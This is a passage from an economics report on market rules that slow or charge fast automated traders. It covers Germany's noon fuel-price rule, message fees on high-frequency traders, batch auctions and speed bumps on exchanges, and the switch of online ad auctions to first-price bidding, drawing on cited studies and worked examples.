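Opposition to the rule grew during the year. In September, ADAC called for an end to it, according to RTL's *Spritpreise* (2026), and the state of Schleswig-Holstein brought the matter before the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the federal states, according to *Kritik an Spritpreisregel* (2026). The rule was apparently still in force on 4 December, but most participants at an economics ministry meeting had spoken in favour of abolishing it, according to the Bundestag's *Forderungen nach Abschaffung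 der 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen* (2026). The government can suspend the rule by decree if the Bundestag and Bundesrat agree.

The government also plans to limit prices directly, through a temporary cap due to start in January 2027. The cap would set a maximum price each weekday, based on recent wholesale costs plus a fixed margin, which is 15.3 cents a litre for E5 petrol according to The News International's *Germany finalises fuel price cap taking effect in January 2027* (2026). This would limit how high a station can start at noon, whatever its reasons for starting high.

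The economics ministry has to report on the noon rule after its first year, and the cap will make that harder. A fuel tax cut had already changed pump prices four weeks after the rule began, so April 2026 may remain the only time researchers can observe the rule on its own.

Researchers could still use those data to compare stations that use pricing software with those that set prices by hand. Jung and colleagues split their results by brand size, region and time of day, but did not make this comparison. Brand size is a poor substitute for software use, since an independent station can buy software too. Earlier research on German stations identified likely software users partly from how often they changed their prices and how fast they responded to rivals. The noon rule has altered both, so researchers would need to classify stations by their behaviour before April 2026 and then compare how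 the two groups' margins changed.

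## Who pays when high-frequency traders are charged for their orders?

In 2012, stock markets in Canada, Italy and Norway tried a milder restriction than Germany's limit on how often petrol stations could raise their prices. They let traders change their prices as often as they liked but charged the fastest ones for it. The fees were small. In Canada, the larger cost seems to have fallen on investors making small and medium-sized trades, who faced a wider gap between buying and selling prices, while the very largest trades became cheaper. Norway exempted the orders most useful to other traders, and researchers found no clear harm there.

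### How market makers earn their money

A market maker offers to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, say $19.99 and $20.01. If one investor sells to it and another buys from it, it earns the difference, called the bid-ask spread. Its standing offers are limit orders, and an investor who accepts one immediately is using a market order. If good news raises the share's value to $20.10 and someone buys at $20.01 before the market maker reacts, the market maker loses 9 cents. Market makers therefore keep cancelling and replacing their orders. *High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (Korajczyk and Murphy, 2019) reports that in Canada, high-frequency market makers, which trade by computer, complete only about 3 per cent of the orders they post. Exchanges and regulators have to process and monitor the unfilled orders too, and some regulators suspect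 that traders place orders to mislead. Charging for messages (orders, changes, cancellations and trades) recovers some of the cost and discourages needless orders.

The speed here is mainly reaction speed. Korajczyk and Murphy generally counted traders as high-frequency if they typically cancelled an order within 250 milliseconds, about the time a person takes to react. A program can cancel that quickly by following a fixed rule, without learning.

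### Canada's message charge

The Investment Industry Regulatory Organization of Canada, which monitors trading, used to recover its costs according to trading volume. On 1 April 2012 it began charging exchanges and brokers for the number of trades and messages instead. Malinova, Park and Riordan write in *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?* (2013) that brokers apparently passed the charges directly to their most active clients, while ordinary investors paid only through commissions. Electronic traders' share of the bill rose from about 80 per cent to more than 95 per cent.

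In April 2012 the rate was roughly 5.5 Canadian cents per trade and 0.022 cents per message. Heavy users of messages had sent an average of about 250,000 each per day in February, which would have cost each of them only $55 a day at that rate. But traders did not know the rate in advance, because it depended on how many messages everyone sent that month. If a few heavy users withdrew, the rest might have to pay much more.

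Malinova and her colleagues compared March with April 2012 for 248 companies on the Toronto Stock Exchange. They used February's records to identify 94 accounts that were in the top 5 per cent both for messages sent and for messages per trade. These made up under 3 per cent of all accounts but sent about 82 per cent of all messages. The researchers adjusted for changes in US market volatility and attributed the remaining change after 1 April to the charge.

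The total number of trades, quotes and cancellations fell by 30 per cent, although trades alone fell by about 10 per cent. Spreads rose by 9 per cent. The researchers knew of no other event that could explain the 30 per cent drop, but they had no comparison group. The value of shares traded also fell by about a quarter, so April may have been a quieter month anyway.

In this draft, the wider spreads did not significantly raise the cost of retail investors' market orders. But their limit orders, which made up 46 per cent of their trading, did worse. Retail investors' returns on all their trades, measured against each day's closing price, fell by about 3.9 basis points (hundredths of a per cent). Institutions paid wider spreads, but their market orders earned more by the end of the day.

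### Why the findings changed

Later versions of the study found that ordinary investors paid more for market orders too. The abstract of one version, *Do Retail Investors Suffer from High Frequency Traders?* (Malinova, Park and Riordan, catalogued under the project's original date of 2012), reports that spreads rose by 13 per cent and that retail investors paid 9 per cent more in effective spreads, which measure what traders actually pay. Costs for institutions using market orders rose by almost 29 per cent, measured by implementation shortfall, the difference between the average price of a whole order and the market price when the institution began trading.

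The latest version on record is a January 2018 working paper with the same title (Malinova, Park and Riordan, 2018). The DeGroote School of Business page *Dr. Katya Malinova* lists publications up to November 2023 and includes no journal version. The abstract probably belongs to the 2018 paper, since Korajczyk and Murphy describe that paper's results in similar terms. They add that costs did not rise significantly for institutions that combined market and limit orders.

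Different data most likely explain the change. The 2013 draft used records from the Toronto exchange, which handled about 62 per cent of Canadian trading by value, and sorted traders by their messages. The 2018 version used the regulator's records and sorted traders by speed. The finding on retail costs had already changed by 2016, when the study was called *Taxing high frequency market making*. The later results deserve more weight because the regulator's records cover more of the market, but the size of the retail effect clearly depends on how researchers measure it.

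### How a small charge can widen the spread

A market maker has to earn enough from ordinary trades to cover its losses on outdated quotes. Suppose it earns *s* cents per share on an ordinary trade, where *s* is half the spread. If news has just moved the share's value by *J* cents, it instead loses *J* − *s*. If this happens in a fraction λ of trades, the market maker breaks even when

$$(1-\lambda)\,s = \lambda\,(J-s), \qquad \text{or} \qquad s = \lambda J$$

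If news is worth 10 cents and quotes are outdated in 5 per cent of trades, *s* is 0.5 cents. If a message charge leads the market maker to update quotes less often, so that they are outdated in 6 per cent of trades, *s* rises to 0.6 cents. An investor buying 200 shares then pays 20 cents more, even though the charge on the messages behind that trade may be less than a cent.

The 2013 estimates imply a similar imbalance. In April there were about 28 messages for every trade, and at the new rate they cost 0.6 cents in total. The effective half-spread rose by 0.35 basis points, or about 20 cents on an average trade of $6,000. The comparison is rough because the averages give small companies as much weight as large ones.

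Market makers and other users of limit orders did not keep the extra 20 cents, because prices moved against them within five minutes of a trade by 0.82 basis points more than before, which outweighed the wider spread. The gain went to those who traded against outdated quotes. High-frequency traders paid the charge, but it also made their machines worse at a service that slower traders use.

### Why the largest trades became cheaper

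Most small investors can buy everything they want at the quoted price, so the spread is their main concern. Institutions split large purchases into many small orders and care more about price impact, which is how far their early purchases push up the price of later ones (Menkveld 2015, *High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders*). In Korajczyk and Murphy's data, the average large trade consisted of 118 smaller ones and took three hours.

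A fast market maker that detects a large buyer can raise its selling price, or buy shares itself before the institution has finished. Korajczyk and Murphy studied nearly 1.2 million trades of at least $100,000 and found that price impact fell by about 15 per cent after the charge began. The fixed part of the cost, which they attribute to the spread, rose by 3 basis points. For a trade worth *S* dollars, the change in cost in basis points was

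$$3.0 - 0.98\,\ln\left(\frac{S}{100{,}000}\right)$$

An institution trading $500,000 of shares paid about $70 more, while one trading $5 million paid about $420 less. The two effects cancelled out at $2.1 million. Only 7 per cent of the institutional trades were larger than this, but they made up about 45 per cent of the value.

The institutions whose past trades had been most profitable benefited most, with their price impact falling by 28 per cent. Many of the large trades probably came from mutual and pension funds, so people who paid more for their own small trades may have recovered some of the money through their savings.

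### Different designs in Italy and Norway

Italy and Norway charged only traders who sent many orders for each trade they completed. The table shows each design and the effects researchers measured.

| | Canada | Italy | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 1 April 2012 | 2 April 2012 | 1 September 2012 |
| **Charge** | About C$0.00022 per message | €0.01 to €0.025 per order above 100 per trade, up to €1,000 a day | NOK 0.05 per message above 70 per trade |
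| **Calculated** | Monthly | Daily | Monthly |
| **Exemptions** | Some for registered market makers | None | Orders left unchanged for over a second; changes that improve price or volume |
| **Spread** | Up 9% to 13% | No significant change | No significant change |
| **Shares on offer** | – | Down 20% to 30% | No significant change |

In Italy, the average number of orders per trade fell from between 30 and 200 to 10 or fewer, so the charge raised almost no money. Friederich and Payne (2015) suggest in *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity* that the few firms affected feared stricter rules unless they changed their behaviour. They compared 51 Italian companies with 51 similar ones in other eurozone countries, over two months before and after the charge began. Spreads stayed the same, but traders offered fewer shares at each price. Price impact rose by about 45 per cent, the opposite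 of what happened to large trades in Canada. The number of shares on offer also fell when rival exchanges were included, so the missing orders had not simply moved elsewhere.

The Italian evidence is disputed. The comparison group cannot rule out the effects of other events specific to Italy. Capelle-Blancard (2015), in *Curbing the growth of stock trading?*, examined the Milan exchange from 2011 to 2013 and concluded that neither this charge nor a later tax on share trading had a meaningful impact.

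Norway's exemptions cover much of what a market maker does. When good news arrives, a market maker raises both its buying and its selling price. The higher buying price does not count towards the limit because it improves on the price available to other traders. The higher selling price counts only if the previous one had lasted less than a second. The exemptions do not help traders who post orders and withdraw them almost immediately.

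*Throttling hyperactive robots* (Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard, 2018) found that the charge had no significant effect on spreads, the number of shares on offer or volatility. It compared shares that attracted many orders per trade with shares that attracted few, which the charge was unlikely to affect. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a rise in spreads as large as the 9 per cent in Canada. However, Oslo's spreads did not widen compared with those for the same shares on rival exchanges, and may have narrowed.

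The charge may also have had little effect because it did little to change the number of orders traders sent per trade. Where a trader had sent more than 50 orders per trade in a share in May, the ratio was on average 36 per cent lower by September. Some of that fall would probably have happened without the charge, since unusually high ratios tend to return to normal. Orders per trade fell in the most affected shares relative to the others, but not by a statistically significant amount.

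### What would make a charge help slower traders

A charge is most likely to help slower traders if it discourages orders that they could never have used. Norway's one-second rule does this fairly well, because an order that disappears in a quarter of a second is no use to a person who needs that long to notice it. Calculating the charge monthly also seems wiser than calculating it daily, because a daily limit penalises market makers for changing their prices on days with a lot of news, when they have to do so most often and quotes are most likely to be out of date.

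Setting the rate in advance would avoid some of the uncertainty that Canadian traders faced. Their message traffic began to fall in the last days of March, before the charge took effect, perhaps because firms were already adjusting their programs. Korajczyk and Murphy found that high-frequency traders' orders fell by about 21 per cent over the first three months. The 2013 draft found a larger drop, roughly 30 per cent, among its heaviest users in April. Traders may have overreacted at first, although the two studies classified them differently.

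Unlike batch auctions or deliberate delays, even a well-designed charge leaves the fastest traders as fast as before. It also cannot help small investors and large institutions equally if small investors need narrow spreads and institutions need protection from traders who detect their orders. Researchers are still working out when these charges succeed. *When is the order-to-trade ratio fee effective?* (Aggarwal, Panchapagesan and Thomas, 2023) examines this question. Canada's regulator proposed an updated fee model in April 2024, to take effect a year later, according to the trading firm Virtu (2024).

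Slower traders may also need help adjusting to a charge that they do not pay directly. In the 2013 draft, institutions shifted towards market orders within a month, as these became more profitable. Retail investors kept using limit orders, although theirs were now doing worse. One month is too short to show whether they would eventually have adjusted, but their brokers could have warned them that limit orders had become riskier.

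## Do batch auctions and deliberate delays protect slower traders?

An exchange can make it less valuable for an order to arrive a few microseconds (millionths of a second) earlier by collecting orders and matching them together in an auction, or by deliberately delaying some of them. Both designs mainly protect market makers, which usually trade by computer. Ordinary investors gain only if market makers then offer better prices. When Taiwan gave up its auctions in 2020, trading costs rose by about 5 per cent, so the auctions had probably been helping investors a little. Deliberate delays have had mixed results.

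### Races that start with public news

Most stock exchanges trade continuously and process orders one at a time, in order of arrival. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, argue that this puts market makers at a disadvantage even against traders who are no faster. Suppose ten firms with identical equipment see the same public news at the same moment. One is a market maker, and the news has made its offer to sell too cheap. It sends a message to withdraw the offer, while the other nine send orders to buy. Nine times out of ten, the exchange will process an order to buy first. With *N* equally fast firms, the market maker loses the race with probability (*N* − 1)/*N*. Economists use the term "sniping" for trading against an outdated quote.

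The market maker recovers its losses through the spread. As in the earlier example, suppose news is worth 10 cents a share and the market maker earns 0.5 cents on each ordinary trade, with 19 ordinary trades for every piece of news. Ordinary traders then pay the market maker 19 × 0.5 = 9.5 cents. A sniper who wins a race earns 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 cents. The market maker loses nine races in ten, so it loses 8.55 cents on average and keeps 0.95 cents. Each of the other nine firms wins one race in ten, so it also averages 0.95 cents, and no firm would do better by switching roles. Together, the ten firms earn the 9.5 cents that ordinary traders paid.

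More competitors would not widen the spread in this model. With 100 firms, the market maker would lose 99 races in 100, but each sniper would also win less often, so the same 9.5 cents would be split 100 ways.

Firms spend much of this money on speed. In 2010, Spread Networks completed a cable between New York and Chicago that cut a message's round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13, at an estimated cost of $300 million. Microwave links soon made the cable obsolete. Each firm has a reason to buy the faster connection, even though all of them would be better off if nobody did, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

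Competition to trade faster does not seem to eliminate the profit from being fast either. Budish and his colleagues studied two investments that track the S&P 500 index of US shares, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. Between 2005 and 2011, the median time their prices stayed out of line fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the median profit from exploiting such a mismatch barely changed.

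### What changes when orders wait for an auction

In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short interval and then matches them all at a single price. A market maker that sees the news before the deadline can withdraw its old quote in time, even if its message arrives after a sniper's. A faster trader has an advantage only when the news comes so late that the faster trader can still react before the deadline and the market maker cannot. If the faster trader is 0.1 milliseconds ahead, and auctions take place every 100 milliseconds, the share of news that arrives in this window is

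$$\frac{0.1}{100} = 0.1\%$$

In a continuous market, the same lead can matter every time.

Even in the remaining 0.1 per cent of cases, fast traders have to compete on price. Suppose news raises a share's value to $20.10 while a slow market maker is still offering shares at $20.01. In a continuous market, the first buyer pays $20.01. In an auction, two fast buyers who both want all the shares on offer have to outbid each other, so the price rises to about $20.10, which the market maker receives despite its outdated quote. The market maker loses this protection if only one fast trader sees the news in time.

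A person would still be too slow to compete at these intervals. Someone who needs 250 milliseconds to react will miss at least two auctions before responding to news. Budish and his colleagues chose short intervals to change the market as little as possible, and suggested that ordinary investors might not notice. Investors would benefit from narrower spreads without having to react faster.

The auctions would also do little to slow a program's learning. At ten auctions a second, each stock would have 234,000 auctions in a US trading day. The Q-learning sellers that took 850,000 rounds to settle in simulation would complete that many in less than four trading days, though a real market would keep changing while they learned.

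### What the races cost investors

Ordinary exchange records leave out failed attempts to trade or cancel, which makes races hard to see. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill obtained the missing messages from the London Stock Exchange, covering nine weeks in 2015. If one order succeeds and several others fail microseconds later, the firms that sent them were probably racing.

Budish (2023) summarises the results in *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions*. Each share in the FTSE 100 index had about one race a minute, typically decided by 5 to 10 microseconds. Races accounted for 22 per cent of trading volume in these shares. Six firms had 82 per cent of the race wins and 87 per cent of the race losses. They did 80 per cent of the sniping but provided only 42 per cent of the quotes that snipers hit, so some of the money went from other market makers to the fastest firms.

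The average race was worth only about £2. Spread over all trading, the cost was 0.42 basis points, or 42p on a trade of £10,000. The researchers estimated that removing the races would cut investors' trading costs by 17 per cent, and that the races cost about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. Both figures are extrapolations, the first assuming that market makers would pass their savings on and the second that other markets resemble London.

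### Why equal and one-sided delays differ

A deliberate delay, or speed bump, is a smaller change than an auction. Exchanges still process orders one by one, but some or all orders wait first. The effect depends on which orders wait. Suppose news breaks, a sniper's order reaches the exchange after 50 microseconds, and the market maker's cancellation arrives after 60. The table shows when each takes effect.

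| | No delay | Everyone waits 350 microseconds | Only orders that trade immediately wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sniper's order** | 50 | 400 | 400 |
| **Market maker's cancellation** | 60 | 410 | 60 |
| **Who wins** | Sniper | Sniper | Market maker |

Delaying everyone equally postpones the race without changing who wins, but a delay that slows snipers and not the market maker gives the market maker a head start that is hard to overcome.

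Baldauf and Mollner (*Asymmetric speed bumps*, 2019) favour the one-sided design. Critics object that it treats traders unequally and that the traders it directly benefits are themselves high-frequency traders. Baldauf and Mollner reply that the delay depends on the type of order, not on who sends it, and that competition should force market makers to pass on some or all of the benefit. Evidence from real exchanges does not always support this prediction about competition.

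The American exchange IEX delays every incoming order and cancellation by 350 microseconds, and this apparently equal delay can still protect slow traders. Investors can leave a hidden order whose price follows the market, and IEX updates that price without delay, as Chen, Foley and colleagues explain in *The Value of a Millisecond* (2016). People who are too slow to update their own orders in time can therefore rely on the exchange to do it.

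Spreads narrowed by 1.8 to 2.9 basis points after IEX became a full exchange in 2016, according to Hu (2019), cited in Le Moign's *Securing Passive Liquidity* (2024). But IEX had used its deliberate delay since 2013, so its new status may have mattered more than the delay.

### Students who could buy speed

Firms rarely disclose what they spend on speed, so Khapko and Zoican set up a laboratory market with 56 students in Toronto for *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019). In each round, three or four students raced to take a profit worth 100 coins, while a computer acting as the market maker tried to cancel the opportunity. Before each race, every student received 10 or 20 coins and chose how many to spend on speed and how many to keep. The students made no other decisions, and the computer then ran the race.

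| Type of delay | Average share of coins spent on speed |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Equal, fixed length | 75% |
| Equal, random length | 71% |
| One-sided, fixed length | 60% |
| One-sided, random length | 59% |

One-sided delays reduced spending on speed by about 20 per cent. Equal delays had no significant effect, whether or not their length was random.

The rules of the game suggest why the students kept buying speed. The computer took 5 seconds on average to cancel, and a student who spent nothing took just as long to place an order. With the middle of three technologies, a student who spent the full 10 coins took only 1.25 seconds on average. If the other two students in a group of three have bought full speed, the third can raise their chance of winning from 10 to about 31 per cent by doing the same, which costs 10 coins and is worth 20.8.

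A one-sided delay of *d* seconds reduces this gain because the computer may cancel before any of the students' orders can take effect. The gain in coins becomes

$$20.8 \times e^{-d/5}$$

This is about 17 coins for a delay of one second, 11 for three seconds and 8 for five. Full speed is still worth 10 coins unless the delay is long, because the students have to beat one another as well as the computer. Longer one-sided delays reduced spending further, by about 8 per cent for every two extra seconds.

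The experiment measured spending on speed, not the prices investors pay. A delay that let market makers withdraw outdated quotes could narrow spreads even if most of that spending continued.

### One-sided delays in Toronto and on Eurex

Two exchanges that introduced one-sided delays had very different results. Chen and colleagues studied TSX Alpha, one of several exchanges that trade Canadian shares. Le Moign studied options on French shares at Eurex, a German exchange. Options are contracts to buy or sell shares at a set price.

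| | TSX Alpha | Eurex |
|---|---|---|
| **Start** | September 2015 | June 2019 |
| **Delay** | 1 to 3 milliseconds, at random | 3 milliseconds |
| **Effect on fast firms** | Market makers on Alpha earned more | Fast traders were less active on Eurex |
| **Quoted spread** | Up 0.66 basis points across Canadian exchanges | Down 15.9% on Eurex |
| **Effective spread** | Up 0.46 basis points on other exchanges | Down 0.6% on Eurex |

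In Toronto, market makers used the delay to avoid trading with large investors. An institution that wants more shares than any one exchange has on offer sends orders to several exchanges at once. Market makers on the Alpha exchange could see the trades elsewhere and withdraw their quotes while the institution's order was still waiting. The share of Alpha's displayed offers withdrawn this way rose from about 14 to about 60 per cent.

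Trading that was probably institutional fell by half on Alpha. Its market makers kept the orders that went to a single exchange, many of which probably came from retail investors. Market makers elsewhere faced a larger share of the costly institutional orders, and spreads there widened. An investor trading C$10,000 of shares on another exchange would have paid about 23 cents more, since a trader pays half the spread.

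Researchers disagree about the size of the damage. Anderson and colleagues (2018), in a Bank of Canada working paper that Khapko and Zoican cite, found no direct effect on spreads. Alpha also changed its fees when it introduced the delay, and market makers had to pay more and post larger orders to avoid waiting. Neither study can fully separate the effect of the delay from the effects of these other changes.

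Ordinary traders may have gained little from the delay on Eurex. The quoted spread fell sharply, but the effective spread hardly moved, and trading volume fell by 5.1 per cent. Spreads also narrowed by 7.2 per cent on the rival exchange Euronext, which had no delay and where fast traders seem to have become more active. Le Moign suggests that traders who moved to Euronext increased competition there.

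A common cause could also explain why both exchanges improved. If the delay alone had narrowed spreads, options that traded only on Eurex should have benefited too, but Le Moign found fewer fast traders and no other significant effect for them. Option markets are also much quieter than share markets. Eurex had about 1,600 trades a day in French share options, spread over thousands of contracts, while French shares on Euronext had more than 323,000. Eurex was apparently satisfied with the delay, since it had extended it to all its share and index options by February 2022.

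### Taiwan gives up its auctions

Taiwan provides the most direct evidence on batch auctions because its whole market changed design at once. Its stock exchange held auctions throughout the day and gradually made them more frequent. Tseng's *Order Choices, Order Execution Quality and Trading Volume* studied two of these changes between 2013 and 2015, when the interval between auctions fell from 20 seconds to 15 and from 10 seconds to 5. Afterwards, traders submitted and cancelled fewer orders, and institutions priced theirs more aggressively. On 23 March 2020, the exchange switched to continuous trading and kept auctions only at the open and close, according to the Taiwan Stock Exchange's *Continuous trading was launched in the Taiwan capital market* (2024).

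Covid-19 was disrupting markets everywhere at the time, so *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compared 100 large Taiwanese companies with similar ones in South Korea. The main comparison also left out February, March and April, but including those months led to similar conclusions.

Market makers lost more to price movements under continuous trading, as Budish and his colleagues had predicted. Prices moved against them by 36 per cent more in the 15 seconds after a trade. But effective spreads rose by only 5.1 per cent, because the part of the spread that market makers kept after these losses fell by about 11 per cent. They may have accepted lower profits, or found it cheaper to manage their holdings when they could trade at any moment.

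For an ordinary investor, the difference was small. Buying NT$100,000 of shares cost about NT$6 more, while the tax on selling them was NT$300. Costs rose mainly for frequently traded shares, where races are more common. In the least-traded third, the two effects cancelled out.

The exchange and the fastest traders probably gained more than investors lost on any single trade. Trading volume rose by 5.8 per cent, which matters to an exchange that earns fees on volume. A later abstract of the study, in the University of Technology Sydney's *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (2022), attributes the increase to races, with extra trading by snipers outweighing a fall in other trading.

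Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reaches the opposite conclusion about investors. It compared Taiwan with Hong Kong and reported narrower spreads and more stable prices under continuous trading. The firm is a large market maker whose business depends partly on speed, so it has a commercial interest in the question. The Korean comparison is more convincing because it matched individual companies by size, trading volume and volatility. Riccò and Wang (2020), by contrast with Citadel Securities, found that spreads had been narrower under Taiwan's auctions.

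The Taiwan Stock Exchange's *Future work plans of the TWSE* (2021) calls the switch a success and notes that orders rose by nearly 50 per cent. That increase does not show whether investors benefited, since races between traders also generate orders.

### When auctions can cost more

Several European exchanges hold auctions lasting less than a second alongside continuous trading. Traders used these auctions more after regulators restricted dark trading, in which venues do not display orders in advance. Zhang and Ibikunle (2023), in *The market quality effects of sub-second frequent batch auctions*, found that when more trading went through the auctions, market makers lost less to better-informed or faster traders, but trading became harder or more expensive overall and prices reflected information less well.

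This does not show what would happen if a whole market switched to batch auctions. They handled only about 1.5 per cent of European trading in January 2019 (Eibelshäuser and Smetak, 2022, *Frequent Batch Auctions and Informed Trading*), and traders could choose between them and the continuous market. The restrictions on dark trading may also have made trading more expensive for other reasons.

Eibelshäuser and Smetak give a theoretical reason why auctions might raise costs. Some buyers know more than the market maker, so a large number of buyers is a sign that the share is worth more. In a sealed auction, the market maker has to set its prices before it knows how many buyers there are.

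Suppose a share is worth $1 if one buyer comes and $2 if two do, and the two cases are equally likely. All shares in the auction sell at the same price, which is the highest offer that finds a buyer. A market maker that offers one share at $1 and a second at $2 breaks even. If it raises the first price to $1.50, it makes 50 cents when only one buyer comes and still breaks even when two do.

A rival might try to undercut it by offering a share at $1.20. With one buyer, the rival would make 20 cents. With two buyers, both shares would sell for $1.50 although they were worth $2, so the rival would lose 50 cents. On average it would lose 15 cents, so the higher price persists even though anyone is free to compete.

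The model predicts that auctions will cost investors more than continuous trading when trading is busy and informed buyers are common. Market makers in Taiwan kept smaller margins after the auctions ended, which is consistent with this prediction, although other costs may explain the fall. In theory, the problem would disappear if traders could make their offers depend on how many buyers turn up.

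### Which exchanges use these designs now

The main new venue is IEX Options, which applies IEX's approach to US options. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved it in September 2025 with a short delay on incoming orders and quotes. IEX will also be able to cancel and reprice users' orders for them, according to Bloomberg Law's *IEX Wins SEC Approval for New Venue Looking to Upend Options* (2025). As on IEX's share exchange, the software that does this matters more than the delay alone, because it can act before a sniper's order arrives.

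Citadel Securities challenged the approval in court, arguing that the exchange addressed a problem that did not exist. The Eleventh Circuit (2026), a US federal appeals court, rejected the challenge on 29 May. It found substantial evidence that races harm the options market, according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Loses Challenge to SEC Approval of New Options Exchange* (2026). The ruling allowed IEX to open the exchange later in 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Securities Loses Court Fight Over New IEX Options Venue* (2026) reported.

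Frequent auctions have spread less than deliberate delays. In 2021, the exchange operator Cboe won approval to hold auctions on one of its smaller US share exchanges, alongside continuous trading, as in Europe. Budish argues that exchanges have little reason to go further, because US share exchanges earn more than $1 billion a year from selling fast connections and data. In his model with Lee and Shim, the first exchange to adopt auctions would attract traders and profit at first, but rivals could copy it and compete the profit away. Exchanges may therefore all keep continuous trading unless a regulator requires a change or makes it worthwhile for one to go first.

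## Who loses when an advertising auction changes its rules?

Most online advertising exchanges changed their auction rules between 2017 and 2019. Under the new rules, advertisers had to bid less than an ad was worth to them to profit, and many lost money because nobody had revised their bidding software. Websites earned more per ad at first, but in most of the switches researchers have measured, the increase faded within two months. Software placed all the bids, so these switches show that machines can be slow to adjust.

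### Two ways to price the same ad

When someone opens a web page, an exchange auctions the ad space within milliseconds. Advertisers usually take part through a buying platform, a company whose software bids for many advertisers at once. The winner pays the second-highest bid in a second-price auction and its own bid in a first-price auction. First-price bidders therefore need to bid less than the ad space is worth to them, which is called bid shading.

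Suppose two bidders compete for an ad slot, and the value of the slot to each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. Under second-price rules, a bidder with a value of 8 should bid 8. A lower bid would not reduce the price, and it would lose some auctions worth winning. If the rival also bids its value, the bidder wins 80 per cent of the time and pays 4 on average when it does, for an expected gain of 0.8 × (8 − 4) = 3.2.

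Under first-price rules, a bidder who still bids 8 pays 8 and gains nothing. If the rival bids half its value, its bids range evenly from 0 to 5, so a bid of *b* up to 5 has an expected gain of

$$\frac{b}{5}\,(8-b)$$

This is highest when *b* is 4. The bidder then wins 80 per cent of the time and pays 4, so it again gains 3.2. Bidding half is the best response for both, and the seller also earns the same as before, which economists call revenue equivalence. The table shows the results, averaged over all possible values, if one or both bidders fail to adjust.

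| | Seller's revenue | Gain of a bidder who shades | Gain of a bidder who does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Second-price auction** | 3.33 | – | 1.67 |
| **First-price, both shade** | 3.33 | 1.67 | – |
| **First-price, one shades** | 5.42 | 0.83 | 0 |
| **First-price, neither shades** | 6.67 | – | 0 |

One slow bidder raises the seller's revenue by 63 per cent. It also halves the gain of the bidder who has adjusted, because that bidder, who has a value of 8, now wins only 40 per cent of the time with a bid of 4. An advertiser that learns quickly therefore still loses if its rivals learn slowly.

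The equilibrium bid depends on the number of bidders, which a real bidding program often does not know. With five bidders in this example, the equilibrium bid for a value of 8 is 6.4, not half the value. The program's own record can also mislead it. It tends to bid low when competition is weak, so its past low bids will have won more often than a low bid would at a busy time. To find out how lower bids would do, it has to try them on purpose.

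### Four switches on one exchange

Goke, Weintraub and colleagues studied websites that sold ads through the exchange Xandr (*Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions*, 2022). The websites switched to first-price auctions in four groups, so the researchers could compare each group with sites that had not yet switched. The last column compares each group's total revenue in the 30 days before and the 30 days after its switch, without adjusting for other causes.

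| Switch | Sites | Price rise on the first day | Time until prices returned | Change in total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **September 2017** | 160 | 73% | More than 60 days | +45% |
| **September 2019** | 44 | 34% | Up to 60 days | −30% |
| **April 2020** | 15 | 41% | About 30 days | −15% |
| **June 2020** | 1 | 63% | About 30 days | +45% |

If every bidder had shaded correctly from the start, prices would have moved to their new level at once and stayed there. Goke and colleagues conclude that some bidders shaded too little and then learned. Websites had told the buying platforms about the change, and every bid request included the auction type, so these bidders did not lack information. Prices also returned faster in the later switches, which suggests that the industry was learning from one switch to the next.

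Websites' revenue sometimes fell even when the price per ad rose. After the September 2019 switch, the sites that switched sold 43 per cent fewer ads and their revenue fell, while revenue at the comparison sites rose by 29 per cent. Some buyers may have moved their spending elsewhere. The fall in revenue in April 2020 is harder to interpret because the comparison sites' revenue fell even more, early in the pandemic.

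Advertisers could use Xandr's own bidding algorithm or someone else's. When the auction rules changed in 2017, the price paid by users of Xandr's algorithm rose by 39 per cent on the first day, but the increase was no longer statistically significant after six days. For other advertisers, the price rose by 84 per cent and stayed high for the full 60 days. Xandr was organising the change, so it was well placed to update its software in time.

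Prices also rose less for users of Xandr's algorithm than for everyone else in September 2019 (27 against 42 per cent) and June 2020 (37 against 67 per cent). The exception was April 2020, when their price rose by 68 per cent and everyone else's by 41 per cent. But they had bought only 3.5 per cent of the ads on those sites and then cut their purchases by 80 per cent. They may have kept buying only the ads they valued most, which would raise the average price they paid even if they were shading heavily.

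### Why prices fell while some ads kept overpaying

Alcobendas and Zeithammer (2023), in *Slim Shading in Ad Auctions*, studied a different platform, which switched in early 2019. Prices on a large US website rose and then returned to their previous level after about five weeks, much as they had on Xandr's exchange. But the researchers could also see individual bids, and they used 19 million of them from four major buying platforms to follow 11 long-running ads from one month before the switch to three months after it.

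Bids on these ads fell by only about 5 per cent on average, and the price paid rose by about 35 per cent. To test whether the bids had fallen enough, the researchers worked out how much an ad would have to be worth to justify each bid. Suppose rivals' highest bids range evenly from 0 to 10, and an advertiser bids 6. It wins 60 per cent of the time, and a bid of 5 would win 50 per cent of the time. If the ad is worth *v*, bidding 6 is the better choice only if

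$$0.6\,(v-6) > 0.5\,(v-5), \qquad \text{or} \qquad v > 11$$

Under second-price rules, the advertiser's best bid was the ad's full value. If the advertiser bid 8 for the same ad under those rules, the ad is worth 8 and a bid of 6 is now too high.

On average, the bids after the switch made sense only if the ads had suddenly become at least 30 per cent more valuable. This gap did not shrink over the three months, and bids for eight of the 11 ads were still shaded too little for most of that time. Rising demand for advertising is an unlikely explanation, because the gap appeared soon after the switch and bids did not generally trend upward afterwards. The buying platforms did not cut back in response to higher prices either, since they bought about twice as many of these ads in the first two months after the switch as before.

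Both findings can be true if the rest of the market adjusted while these ads did not. The buying platforms may have used better strategies for new ads and left the old ones running on old settings. Average bids would then have fallen as new campaigns replaced old ones, even if no existing campaign had adjusted its bids. Other bidders may also have shaded their bids more than they needed to, or moved their spending to other websites. Alcobendas and Zeithammer could not tell which happened. They also warn that long-running ads with so many bids are not typical of the market.

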